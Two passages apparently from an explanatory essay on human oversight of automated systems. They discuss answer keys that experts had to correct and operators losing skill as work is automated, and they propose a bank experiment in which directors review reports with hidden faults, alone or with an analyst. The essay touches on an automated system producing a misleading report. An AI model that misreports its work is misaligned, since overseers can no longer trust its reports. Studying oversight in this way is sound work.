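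The division makes most sense when people can state the goal precisely and have tested the check against something other than approval. Chandra and colleagues' physics problems come close because each has a definite answer, but experts still had to correct the answer key. The objection is stronger for goals such as reducing harm to customers. Li and colleagues accept part of it, saying that whoever signs off on a system needs evidence, time and the power to intervene. They also cite the old problem that automation gives operators less practice but leaves them the hardest cases. If the bank's analysts stop reviewing ordinary payments, they may lose the knowledge they need to recognise a misleading report.

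Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying such problems with tasks that only experts can judge. The bank could give its directors reports on past projects whose results it already knows, including some with hidden faults like the missing complaints form. Half the directors would work alone and half with an analyst who knows the systems. If those working alone approved more of the faulty projects, the bank would still need people who know the work to help judge it.
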